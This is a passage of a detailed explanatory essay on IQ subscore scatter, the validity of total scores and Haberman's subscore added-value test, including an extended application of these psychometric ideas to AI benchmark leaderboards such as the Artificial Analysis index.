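A corrected threshold identifies unusual profiles, but a profile can be unusual without making the total meaningless. A threshold set to flag the most scattered 6.7% of people will flag about that many, whether or not their totals are less meaningful than other people's. Orsini and colleagues agree with an anonymous reviewer that an IQ remains interpretable even when the range is large and rare. In their view, a composite always reflects what its parts have in common, and a tester who finds a large range should then explain it.

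### The evidence that scatter changes what the total measures

Defenders of the rule needed evidence that the total score works worse for people with scattered scores. Fiorello, Hale and colleagues (2002) offered some of the first in *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles*. They studied 873 children with full-scale IQs from 80 to 120 who had taken the WISC-III and an achievement test. They classed a profile as variable if any two of the child's four index scores differed by a statistically significant amount, which gave 707 variable profiles and 166 flat ones. The two groups had almost identical average IQs, 100.24 and 100.21.

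The researchers then used commonality analysis, a form of regression that divides the variance in the FSIQ into unique variance, which only one index accounts for, and shared variance, which two or more indexes account for jointly.

| Group | Children | Unique variance | Variance shared by all four indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat profile | 166 | 9% | 64% |
| Variable profile | 707 | 61% | 2% |
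| Learning disability | 47 | 58% | 3% |
| ADHD | 51 | 47% | 2% |

Fiorello and colleagues concluded that the FSIQ may not adequately represent general ability for about four-fifths of typical children. They suggested that it might be "simply an ability summary" rather than a measure of an underlying trait. In 2007, Fiorello and other colleagues repeated the analysis with the WISC-IV in children with learning disabilities, ADHD or brain injuries. Slaughter reports that the shared variance was below 3% in all three groups.

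The contrast between flat and variable profiles is much less informative than it appears, because the way the researchers formed the groups would produce it anyway. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, about half of all people will have scores within 10 points of each other. Among these people the correlation is about 0.91, because they were selected for having scores that agree. Among everyone else it is about 0.24. The first group therefore appears to have one ability and the second two, even though the same process generated all the scores.

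The results for children with disabilities avoid this problem because a diagnosis, not a flat or variable profile, defined those groups. But the samples of 47 and 51 were small, and the flat-profile group was not a fair comparison for them. Leaving out children with very low or high totals also removes some of the variation that the indexes share. Slaughter notes that Jason Dana and Robyn Dawes criticized this exclusion in their reply to the 2007 study and questioned the use of commonality analysis instead of a more standard method.

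The usual alternative is factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying variables are needed to explain the correlations among the subtests. Watkins and Canivez (2022), in *Assessing the Psychometric Utility of IQ Scores*, describe the internal structure it reveals as the statistical rationale for how a test is scored. In 2007, Mark Daniel used factor analysis in another reply to Fiorello's group. According to Slaughter, he found that the FSIQ was still a valid estimate of general ability in both flat and scattered profile groups.

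*Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score* (McGill, 2016) applied factor analysis to the KABC-II scores of 1,209 children who reached the 23-point threshold. The test's five expected factors still appeared. The general factor accounted for about 30% of the total variance in subtest scores and 50% to 60% of the variance the subtests shared. Short-term memory made the next largest contribution, at most 9% of the total variance and 16% of the shared variance. Selecting children with scattered profiles lowers the correlations between the part scores, which makes a general factor harder to find.

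These studies show that a general factor exists within groups of people who have scattered scores, but they do not show that the total describes any one person in the group well. A general factor can account for most of the common variance among a thousand children even when one of them has excellent verbal skills and very slow processing.

### Whether the total still predicts achievement

Prediction is easier to test, because researchers can compare the total with something outside the IQ test. Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007), in *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability*, compared children with and without significant differences between their index scores. They used three samples:

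- 412 children who had taken the WISC-III and a matching achievement test
- 460 children in special education
- 136 children who had taken the WISC-IV and a newer achievement test

In each sample, they matched the scattered and unscattered children on FSIQ, age, gender, and race or ethnicity. In the special education sample, they also matched them on type of disability. They then tested whether scatter changed the relationship between IQ and scores in reading and mathematics. In simplified form, the analysis fits this equation:

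achievement = *a* + *b* × FSIQ + *c* × scatter + *d* × (FSIQ × scatter)

The term with *c* shows whether children with scattered scores do better or worse than others with the same IQ. The term with *d* shows whether an extra IQ point predicts a smaller improvement for them. If scatter made IQ much less predictive, *d* would be clearly negative and would cancel much of *b*.

The FSIQ significantly predicted reading and mathematics in all three samples. Neither scatter nor its interaction with the FSIQ made a statistically significant difference in any sample.

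The smallest sample is weak evidence by itself. If its 136 children formed 68 matched pairs, the study could easily have missed a fall in the correlation with achievement from 0.6 to 0.4. The two larger samples rule out more, and later studies with other tests reached the same conclusion. Slaughter describes several of them:

- Kotz and colleagues (2008) obtained the same result with the Differential Ability Scales, another children's test. They examined rare differences between part scores as well as statistically significant ones.
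- Freberg and colleagues (2008) found that the WISC-III FSIQ predicted later achievement despite scatter.
- McGill's earlier dissertation (2013) found that the total on the Woodcock-Johnson III accounted for 39% to 60% of the variance in achievement among people with scattered scores.

In the KABC-II study, McGill again found that the total score strongly predicted achievement in children with scattered scores, while the five subscores added little. The largest addition came from a measure of acquired knowledge, which explained a further 9% of the variance in reading among 13- to 18-year-olds.

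Slaughter tested adults, whom earlier researchers had largely neglected. Her sample was 1,211 people referred to a university clinic, 616 of whom had significant scatter on the WAIS-IV. In the scattered group, the FSIQ had large effects on every area of achievement. The four index scores together made a statistically significant addition, but each added only a trivial amount.

Fiorello and colleagues had already raised a sound objection to part of this evidence. Many of the studies enter the FSIQ into the regression first and then measure how much the index scores add. Because the FSIQ and the indexes consist largely of the same subtests, the regression attributes their shared predictive power to whichever is entered first. When Hale, Fiorello and others reversed the order in 2001, the indexes accounted for most of the prediction and the FSIQ added little. The small additions from index scores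 therefore do not prove that the FSIQ is the better measure. But the objection does not support the claim about scatter, because Watkins, Glutting and Lei tested whether the FSIQ predicts differently in two groups, and that result does not depend on the order of entry.

McGill's 2013 results also gave the rule some support. The part scores added between 3% and 33% to the variance explained, and they added more as scatter increased, especially in reading. The total remained a good predictor, but for people with very uneven scores the profile contained extra information. Whether a subscore adds enough to be worth reporting is a separate question with its own tests.

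A calculation helps explain why scatter does so little harm to prediction. The person with index scores of 125, 115, 113 and 98 has a plain average of 112.75. If success in reading depends 40% on verbal comprehension and 20% on each of the other three, the properly weighted score is 115.2, so the plain average is only 2.5 points too low. If the verbal score (125) and the processing speed score (98) were swapped, the weighted score would be 109.8, and the plain average would be 3 points too high. With these weights, a 27-point range therefore causes an error of no more than 3 points in either direction. Across a group, errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

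If the outcome depended on processing speed alone, the average would be nearly 15 points too high for this person, so the evidence on reading and mathematics does not extend to every narrow skill. Also, a regression with an interaction term tests only whether the total becomes a weaker guide on average, so it would not detect larger individual errors that fall equally above and below the predicted score.

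The evidence has had a limited effect on practice. Kaufman returned to the subject in a 2016 chapter on WISC-V scatter with Troy Courville, Diane Coalson and Susan Raiford. Its tables list the range that counts as unusual at five levels of rarity. This is closer to what Orsini and colleagues recommended than a single 23-point threshold. Slaughter nevertheless cites the chapter among works suggesting that significant variability makes the total an invalid measure of overall ability.

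### Differences between index scores change over time

A tester who discards the total has to rely on the profile, and profiles are less stable than totals. *Long-term stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children--Fourth Edition* (2013) reported on 344 students whom two school districts had tested twice for special education, on average 2.84 years apart. The correlation between the first and second scores was 0.82 for the FSIQ, 0.65 to 0.76 for the four indexes, and a median of 0.56 for the subtests.

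The differences between scores are even less stable. At an outpatient neuropsychology clinic, 225 children and adolescents took the WISC-V twice, on average 2.6 years apart. The FSIQ and two of the five indexes had stability coefficients above 0.80. The average coefficient was 0.36 for differences between a child's own index scores and 0.26 for differences between subtest scores.

The formula for the reliability of a difference predicts about this figure. If two indexes each have a stability of 0.70 and correlate at 0.50, the stability of their difference is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what is stable in both but keeps the errors of both.

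Unusual profiles also tended not to recur. The researchers measured agreement between the two occasions with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For rare differences and unusual scatter, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. A child whose FSIQ is "uninterpretable" at age 9 may therefore have an interpretable one at 12.

Some of this change may be real, since children develop unevenly and many in the two samples were probably receiving help. But a psychologist who plans several years of teaching around a gap between two index scores needs the gap to last, whatever the reason it might change. A psychologist who follows the 23-point rule would base those plans on some of the least stable scores on the test instead of the most stable one.

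### Gifted children

Support for the rule remains strongest among psychologists who test gifted children, because these children often have very uneven scores. Orsini and colleagues cite French research in which about 87% of a gifted sample had a range above the threshold. Of 334 gifted children who took the WISC-IV at eight sites in the United States, 235 (70%) had a range of 23 points or more. Their average scores fell from 133 in Verbal Comprehension to 112 in Processing Speed.

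Orsini and colleagues argue that the French figure shows only that the threshold is wrong, not that gifted children have more uneven profiles than other children. The threshold is wrong, but that cannot fully explain the French figure, because the estimate for American children in general was 44% on the same test.

How the gifted samples were chosen explains some of the remaining difference. A child could join the American sample by scoring at least 130 on any one index. If the indexes correlate at 0.5, a child with 130 on one index will score about 115 on each of the others on average. Selection alone therefore creates a gap of about 15 points, and ordinary variation among the other scores adds to the scatter. Any group whose members qualify on their best score will look scattered, including AI models chosen for a record result on a single benchmark.

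A WISC-V study of 390 gifted children at seven American sites has renewed the argument. Most of the children, some of whom also had disabilities, had index scores that differed by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that these gaps undermined the use of the FSIQ to identify gifted children, and recommended that schools accept any of six broad scores, including the GAI and the FSIQ, as evidence of giftedness.

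Their case for not requiring the FSIQ does not depend on the claim that it is uninterpretable. A gifted programme that teaches advanced reasoning has little reason to turn away a child for working slowly with pencil and paper. If processing speed matters less for the programme than it does for the FSIQ, the school should use a total that gives it less weight, even if every child's scores had a range below 23 points.

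However, a school that accepts the best of six scores will admit more children whose true ability is below the cut-off if it uses the same cut-off as for a single score. Each score contains some measurement error, and a child's highest score is more likely than the others to have been raised by that error. The six scores overlap heavily, which limits the effect.

An IQ score still predicts reading and mathematics achievement, the outcomes researchers have tested most, when its subscores are scattered. But it describes a person with scattered subscores poorly, and that is true without setting a threshold for scatter. For the person with scores of 125, 115, 113 and 98, the average of about 113 is a reasonable basis for predicting broad achievement, but it understates verbal comprehension by 12 points and overstates processing speed by 15.

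## Applying the scatter rule to AI models

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, appears to break the 23-point rule. In early November 2026, Raschka's category scores for it ran from 13.0 in Science to 40.6 in Knowledge Work, a range of 27.6 points.

That range can't be compared with the rule's 23 points. IQ indexes share one scale, but the AA Index's category scores are raw percentages and Elo conversions, so a gap between two of them also reflects differences in test difficulty.

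Two tests can produce very different scores simply because one is harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores are 32 points apart, but each was the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded on that test. A tester who applied the scatter rule to raw percentages would wrongly treat the Humanity's Last Exam result as a weakness and discard the model's overall score.

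Difficulty does not explain all of Mistral Large 4's range. At the launch of version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.8 in Science. A model that matched the best result on all three Knowledge Work evaluations would have scored 61.6 in that category. Mistral Large 4 was therefore at most 21 points behind the best model in Knowledge Work and at least 46 points behind in Science. Relative to the leading models, it is weaker in science than in knowledge work, but this may not be true relative to ordinary models, many of which may score close to zero in Science.

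### Standardising the four scores

To put the categories on a common scale, a tester needs the average and standard deviation of each one in a reference population:

standardised score = 100 + 15 × (model's score − population average) / population standard deviation

However, few complete profiles are available. In early November, Raschka's gallery of model architectures had 110 entries, of which 15 had a version 5.0 total and 17 had a score in at least one category. The gallery also leaves out most closed frontier models, because their developers rarely publish the architectures. These data are too sparse to standardise scores across a range of current models or to report which models the rule would flag.

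The averages and standard deviations below are therefore invented, and only Mistral Large 4's raw scores (40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7) are real. Categories are in the order Knowledge Work, Coding, Science, General.

| Reference population | Category averages | Standard deviation | Mistral Large 4, standardised | Range | Flagged at 23 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 22, 12, 8, 22 | 14 | 120, 107, 105, 110 | 15 | No |
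| Recent models | 36, 24, 22, 32 | 12 | 106, 94, 89, 100 | 17 | No |
| Frontier models only | 54, 44, 47, 46 | 8 | 75, 53, 36, 73 | 39 | Yes |

The same four results give an unremarkable profile when compared with all models (first row) and a very uneven one when compared with frontier models (third row). A Science score of 13.0 is slightly above the average for all models but 34 points below the average for frontier models. Each point also counts for more in the frontier comparison, because frontier models differ less from one another.

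The rule's result depends on the standard deviations as much as on the averages. If the standard deviation of frontier models' Science scores were 14 instead of 8, Mistral Large 4's standardised Science score would be 64. Coding would then be its lowest score, its range would be 22 points, and the rule would no longer flag it.

A small gap in raw scores becomes a large one on the IQ-like scale when the population's scores are close together. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported AutomationBench-AA scores of 69% for GPT-6 Astra, 67% for Grok 4.6, 62% for GLM-5.3 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard deviation among these four models is 3.6 points, so the 9-point gap between first and last becomes 37 points on that scale. In a broader population with a standard deviation of 20, the same gap would be about 7 points.

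A frontier-only population is also a doubtful choice for Mistral Large 4, which would be more than four standard deviations below that population's average in Science. Norms for human tests describe the group the test-taker belongs to. A buyer choosing between Mistral Large 4 and a frontier model may still want the comparison, but it shows how far Mistral Large 4 trails the leaders in each field, not whether its total is meaningful.

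Artificial Analysis already sorts models into comparison classes that could serve as reference populations. According to its *Mistral Small 4* page, it compares open-weight models with others of similar size, and proprietary models with any model in the same price range. The largest open-weight class starts at 150 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Mistral Large 4 falls in that class, with a trillion parameters according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. But Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page lists the preview version as proprietary. The preview scored 25 and the release 26, but a tester using these classes would standardise them against different groups because Mistral changed the licence.

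### How many models the rule would flag

The share of models with a range of 23 points or more depends on how strongly the four category scores correlate. As with the Wechsler indexes, only the part of each score that is separate from the others affects the range, and its standard deviation is 15 × √(1 − *r*). Dividing 23 by that figure gives the threshold in standard deviations, *w*. If the scores follow a normal distribution and all pairs correlate equally, then:

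share flagged = 1 − 4 ∫ φ(x) [Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)]³ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of a given point. The integral covers every position x that the lowest score could take. The bracket is the chance that another score lies within *w* above the lowest, and it is cubed because all three other scores must do so. The factor of 4 accounts for the fact that any of the four scores could be the lowest.

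At a correlation of 0.79, the separate part has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.21, or 6.87 points. The threshold is then 23 / 6.87, or 3.35 standard deviations, and the formula gives a share of 8%. At a correlation of 0.5, the separate part has a standard deviation of 10.61 points, so the threshold falls to 2.17 standard deviations and the share rises to 42%.

The table adds a third case, and applies Orsini and colleagues' correction (the average range plus 1.5 standard deviations of the range, rounded up).

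| Correlation between categories | Threshold in standard deviations (*w*) | Share with a range of 23 points or more | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.17 | 42% | 36 points |
| 0.79 | 3.35 | 8% | 24 points |
| 0.88 | 4.43 | 1% | 18 points |

At 0.79 the corrected threshold is almost the same as the original 23 points, but only by coincidence.

The figure of 0.79 is the average rank correlation between twelve individual benchmarks in *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026). Category scores should correlate more strongly, because averaging several benchmarks cancels some of what is peculiar to each. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79, two categories that each combine two benchmarks with weights of 60% and 40% will correlate at 0.79 / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.79), or 0.88. In the third row, which uses that correlation, the rule flags only one model in a hundred.

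A narrower population has the opposite effect. At a correlation of 0.79, overall ability accounts for 79% of the variance in each score and the separate part for 21%. Suppose a tester keeps only models of similar overall ability, so that the standard deviation of overall ability falls by about half. The shared variance falls to about a quarter, or roughly 21% of the original total, while the separate variance stays at 21%. The correlation is now about 0.5, and the rule flags four models in ten instead of one in twelve, although no model's results have changed. Each score's standard deviation is also smaller, so a range of 15 points on the full population's scale becomes 23 on the narrower population's scale.

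Real data provide some evidence of this effect. Zhu notes that when Kearns adjusted scores on an older leaderboard for model size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. With four scores, the flag rate is about 27% at a correlation of 0.64 and about 44% at 0.48.

All these rates assume roughly normal scores, which AI benchmarks often do not produce. In Zhu's data, most results on the original CritPt and on Humanity's Last Exam were near zero, and a few were much higher. Suppose 90 of 100 models score 0 on a physics test and the other ten score 50. The average is 5 and the standard deviation is 15, so each of the ten gets a standardised score of 145. On a test with normally distributed scores, the top tenth of models would average about 126. A model in the top tenth on both tests could therefore have a gap of 19 points only because the two distributions have different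 shapes.

Publishers of human tests usually avoid this by converting ranks to a normal scale. Artificial Analysis takes a related approach with its personality test for models. For each personality index, it averages standardised ratings and then ranks the result from 1 to 100 across all the models tested, according to its *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Ranking would also reduce the distortion in capability scores, but it could not separate the 90 models tied at zero.

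### Models as test-takers

An AI model can appear in a norm sample several times, once for each effort setting, whereas a person appears in the norm sample of an IQ test only once. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as five models, with totals of 38 at low effort, 43 at medium, 47 at high, 50 at extra-high and 49 at maximum.

Counting each setting of a model as a separate entry changes the norms. The Mistral page gives totals for five entries: 26 and 23 for two settings of Mistral Large 4, 25 for its preview, 5 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and 4 for Mistral Small 4. If these five were the reference population, the average would be 16.6 and Mistral Large 4 at its higher setting would have a standardised total of 114. If Mistral Large 4 counted only once, at that setting, the average would be 11.7 and its standardised total 121. Five entries are far too few for norms, but a leaderboard with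 many settings of a few popular models would be distorted in the same way.

Duplicates can also change how closely the benchmarks seem to agree. Zhu began with 548 configurations, each a model at one setting, of which 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu kept only the best setting of each model, the 96 fell to 89 and the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A threshold based on correlations would also be sensitive to duplicates.

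A model's test results sometimes include another model's answers. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to Claude Fable 5 on to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, 9% of AA-Omniscience questions and 2% of the professional tasks in GDPval-AA. The older model therefore contributed more to some of Claude Fable 5's subscores than to others. The combined results are the relevant ones for a buyer who will use the same service with the same safeguards, but they describe Claude Fable 5 itself slightly inaccurately, by an amount that differs from test to test.

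Private questions and answers make it harder to train a model on the tests. In Artificial Analysis's index, they make up 80% of the weight in Knowledge Work, 60% in Coding and General, and 40% in Science. A developer who trained on all the public questions and answers could therefore raise a model's Science score more easily than its Knowledge Work score.

Standardising removes this effect only if all developers train towards the same benchmark, in which case the average rises and no model gains an advantage. If one developer abstains, its model looks weak on that benchmark, and the rule would flag the model's profile as uneven because of other companies' training choices.

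Developers can also change a subscore by changing a model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and its accuracy improved only modestly. The lower hallucination rate alone would add about 8 points to a model's General score at the current weights. A model that declines to answer when unsure is more useful, but those 8 points are not evidence that it knows more.

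**Missing results.** The Mistral page has no current total for five of its ten Mistral entries, mostly older or smaller models. In Zhu's July data, more than 400 configurations had results on most of the academic benchmarks, but only 112 to 121 had results on three of the four benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu describes the 96 with complete results as frontier configurations. A tester who tries to include "all models" but requires complete results will therefore get a sample closer to the frontier-only population, with its higher flag rate.

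**A changing population.** Intelligence test publishers can use the same norms for years. The WISC-IV appeared in 2003 and its successor in 2014. But in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on its index, and marked six entries that had arrived in the previous eight days. Norms set for frontier models at the start of that month would have been out of date by the end.

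New models can make an old model's profile more uneven. Suppose a model is average in both Knowledge Work and Science, and new models then raise the population average in Science by one standard deviation. The old model's standardised Science score falls from 100 to 85. It now has a 15-point gap between the two scores, although it would give the same answers as before.

The tests change as well. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the AA Index at its release, 53 under version 4.3 (the newsletter The Code reproduced the announcement) and 49 under version 5.0, all within about two months. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced some of the AI models that grade answers, which changed most totals by less than a point but raised Muse Spark 1.2's by 2.7. If all of that increase came from coding, which was then 24% of the index, the model's coding score rose by about 11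 points.

### A scale without a reference population

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid most of these problems by comparing a model with the demands of a task instead of with other models. Similarly, an athlete's 85% success rate in the high jump is not much use without the heights of the bars. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict what will happen at three.

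Prunty and colleagues use an AI model to rate how much each benchmark question demands of each of 18 abilities, such as working memory, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then infer the tested model's level in each ability from the questions it gets right and wrong. The release of a stronger rival would not change that level.

But comparing one ability with another still requires a judgement about how common each is among people. When the researchers wrote the scale, they were guided by how many people would have an ability at each level. Level 1 is for demands that most adults would meet, and level 5 is for those that only a small minority would. A model at level 4 in memory and level 2 in reasoning is uneven in the sense that fewer people would match its memory than its reasoning. How meaningful that gap is depends on how good the researchers' estimates of each level's rarity are.

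### What a usable rule would specify

A rule for AI models would need more detail than "a range of 23 points". One version might use the category scores from version 5.0.1 of the AA Index, collected on a stated date. The comparison group would include every model released in the previous 12 months with results on all nine evaluations, counted once at its highest-scoring setting. The rule would convert each category's scores to ranks, then flag any model whose ranks had a wider range across categories than those of 95% of the group.

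These choices are debatable. The highest-scoring setting suits buyers who will pay for it, but buyers who need cheap answers should compare models at low effort. A 12-month window gives a larger sample than a three-month one but includes models that few people would still choose. The publisher would have to state these choices in advance, because someone who chooses the population after seeing the results can often pick one that produces the verdict they want.

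The population also has to be large enough. The most scattered 5% of 15 complete profiles is less than one model. Even with 100 profiles it is only five models, so a few new releases could move the threshold by several points. The publisher should therefore give a margin of error for the threshold and keep the same norms for a fixed period, such as a quarter.

Subscores need margins of error too. Suppose Mistral Large 4 solved 13% of the 70 tasks in one Science evaluation and 13% of the 40 in the other, and always got the same result when it repeated a task. A different sample of similar tasks would still typically change its Science score by about 3.2 points. On the invented frontier norms above, that is 6 standardised points, enough to change the verdict for any model near the threshold.

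Finally, the publisher would have to say what a flag means and provide evidence for it. If a flag means that the total predicts less well, the publisher could test this by comparing flagged and unflagged models with similar totals on work outside the index, as Watkins, Glutting and Lei did with children's school achievement. Without such evidence, the rule can identify models with unusual profiles but doesn't justify discarding their totals.

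## When a subscore tells you something the total does not

A tester who discards a model's total must rely on its subscores, but a subscore can measure the skill it is named after less accurately than the total does. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) showed this in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, using the teaching exam behind Mary's score report. They divided its mathematics and science questions into three parallel short forms, each with ten questions per subject. Science scores on two of the forms correlated at only 0.42. The science score on one form correlated at 0.50 with the total on the other, even though half of that total was mathematics.

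Teachers who acted on the ten-question scores would have made many mistakes. On the first form, 6,035 examinees scored in roughly the bottom quarter in science. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of them scored above that level.

### Haberman's test

In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2005), the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a rule for this comparison. A subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the test-taker's true subscore better than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the test-taker would get over endless parallel versions of that part of the test.

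The measure of accuracy is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. Without any results, the best guess for each test-taker is the group average. PRMSE is the share of that guess's squared error that a better prediction removes:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction / variance of the true subscores)

A value of 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. For the two predictors that matter here, the formula simplifies to:

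PRMSE from the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE from the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

A subscore differs from the true subscore only by measurement error, so its PRMSE equals its reliability. The total has measurement error too and also covers other skills, so its PRMSE formula has two factors.

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. Whether the subscore adds information beyond the total then depends on how closely the skill it measures correlates with overall ability.

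| | True correlation of 0.90 | True correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| PRMSE from the subscore | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PRMSE from the total | 0.90² × 0.95 = 0.77 | 0.75² × 0.95 = 0.53 |
| Value-added ratio | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| Worth reporting? | No | Yes |

The break-even correlation is √(0.70 / 0.95), or about 0.86. The value-added ratio in the table is the first PRMSE divided by the second, so a subscore passes if its ratio is above 1.

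Testers can't directly observe the correlation between two subscores' true scores, so they estimate it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Two subscores that correlate at 0.45 may look distinct, but if each has a reliability of 0.50, the estimated correlation between their true scores is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offered a shortcut for test designers:

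value-added ratio ≈ 1.15 + 0.51 × (subscore reliability) − 0.67 × (true correlation with the rest of the test)

Feinberg and Wainer's equation estimates whether a subscore tells you something the total does not. They tried it on a medical residency exam and a public health exam with six subscores each, and the same four of the twelve subscores passed under the equation and the full calculation. Haberman, Sinharay and a colleague later objected that the equation is often inaccurate, and Feinberg and Wainer defended it as a useful approximation. The full calculation needs little more data, so the equation is mainly useful for planning a test.

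Even a long subtest can produce a subscore that is less informative than the total. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a school reading test with 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions. The vocabulary subscore has a reliability of 0.85, but the total predicts true vocabulary slightly better, at 0.87, because most of the total is vocabulary. A category that makes up most of an index has the same problem, since its subscore and the total measure almost the same thing.

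A subscore can measure something statistically distinct and still predict it less well than the total does. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning* reports on a questionnaire completed by 827 healthcare students. A model that treated satisfaction and self-confidence as separate factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. Yet each subscale had a reliability of 0.71, lower than the total's values of 0.80 for predicting satisfaction and 0.90 for predicting self-confidence.

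### Augmented subscores

A test publisher does not have to choose between a subscore and the total. In 2000, Howard Wainer and colleagues proposed the augmented subscore, which estimates a skill from its own subscore and all the others, giving more weight to those most closely correlated with it. Haberman's simpler version combines the subscore with the total:

estimate = average subscore + *a* × (subscore − average subscore) + *b* × (total − average total)

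The weights *a* and *b* depend on the reliabilities, standard deviations and correlations. For Mary's mathematics test, they are 0.62 and 0.11. She scored 12 on the test, against an average of 19.4, and her total of 75 was close to the average of 78.6. The estimate of her true mathematics score is 13.1 from the subscore alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from both.

On the full 30-question subtests of Mary's exam, only mathematics passes Haberman's test, but the augmented version is more accurate in every subject.

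| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | PRMSE from the augmented subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Haberman and Sinharay later said that an augmented subscore should close at least 10% of the gap between 1 and the better of the other two values. In mathematics that means reaching 0.865, so even the smallest gain in the table is enough.

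Sinharay and colleagues concede that the public may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing. Augmentation also makes a specialised AI model look less specialised, because it pulls each subscore towards the value typical for a model with its other results. An augmented coding score may be the best available prediction of how a model will do on new coding tasks, but a publisher could not use augmented scores as evidence that the model's abilities are even.

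### How often subscores pass

Most subscores on educational tests do not have added value. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 tests in actual use. Sixteen had no subscore with added value, although several of them reported subscores anyway. In the other nine, only some subscores had added value, and those tests had an average of at least 24 questions per subscore. Simulations suggested that to have added value, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85. Sinharay (2010) found in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value* that augmented subscores had added value more often.

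*The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (Meijer, Boevé and colleagues, 2017) examined two psychology exams at a Dutch university, and all four subscores failed Haberman's test. One exam had separate scores for factual knowledge and conceptual understanding, with reliabilities of 0.52 and 0.58. The paper gives the total's PRMSE as 0.80 for both, but Haberman's formula doesn't allow a value above the total's own reliability, which was 0.71. A value of about 0.70 would still exceed both subscores' reliabilities.

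Scores from large sections with different content are more likely to have added value. Haberman found that both section scores of the SAT, the American college admission test, had added value, but none of its subtest scores did. Wedman and Lyrén's *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (2015) applied seven methods to the Swedish admission test, which by then had a verbal and a quantitative section of 80 questions each. Both sections passed under every method. The subtests had between 12 and 40 questions, and almost all of them passed under some methods but none under others. Wedman and Lyrén recommend Haberman's method for its theoretical basis, along with an equivalent index by Robert Brennan that also gives the number of questions a failing subtest would need to pass. In the first column of the worked example above, a 20-question subtest would need about 29 questions.

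These pass rates come mostly from tests that mark each answer right or wrong. *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* (Gorney and Sinharay, 2024) found that subscores pass more often when questions give partial credit. This finding is relevant to AutomationBench-AA, for example.

Haberman's test compares two estimates computed from a sample of test-takers, so its result is subject to sampling error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, showed how to check whether the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) also notes that the usual procedure does not account for sampling variability.

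With thousands of examinees, sampling error matters only for close cases, but an AI leaderboard may have a few dozen models. The subscore that passed in the worked example had a true correlation of 0.75 and a PRMSE of 0.70, against 0.53 for the total. In a sample of 1,000 test-takers, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.78, so the total's PRMSE lies between 0.49 and 0.57 and the subscore clearly passes. With 30 models, the interval runs from 0.53 to 0.87, and the total's PRMSE could be between 0.27 and 0.73. The subscore might fail, since the top of that range is above 0.70. This calculation also leaves out the uncertainty in the two reliabilities.

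### The reliability of small benchmarks

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its designers could have written, and a different sample would give a different score. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 40% of the AA Index's coding category, has 66 tasks. If a model solves half of them, the standard error from task sampling is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 66) = 0.062, or about 6 points

Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, but this reduces the standard error only if the results vary between attempts. If the model always solves the same 33 tasks and fails the rest, the standard error is still 6 points.

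A 6-point error matters more when the models' true scores are closer together. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as they might across a wide range of models, the reliability is 20² / (20² + 6.2²), or 0.91. Frontier models are much closer together. In September, the scores of four leading models on AutomationBench-AA had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the true standard deviation on Terminal-Bench is 5 points, the reliability falls to 5² / (5² + 6.2²), or about 0.4.

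The table repeats the calculation for other evaluations in the AA Index, again for models that solve half the tasks.

| Evaluation | Tasks | Standard error | Reliability if true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points | Reliability if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 40 | 7.9 points | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 0.91 | 0.40 |
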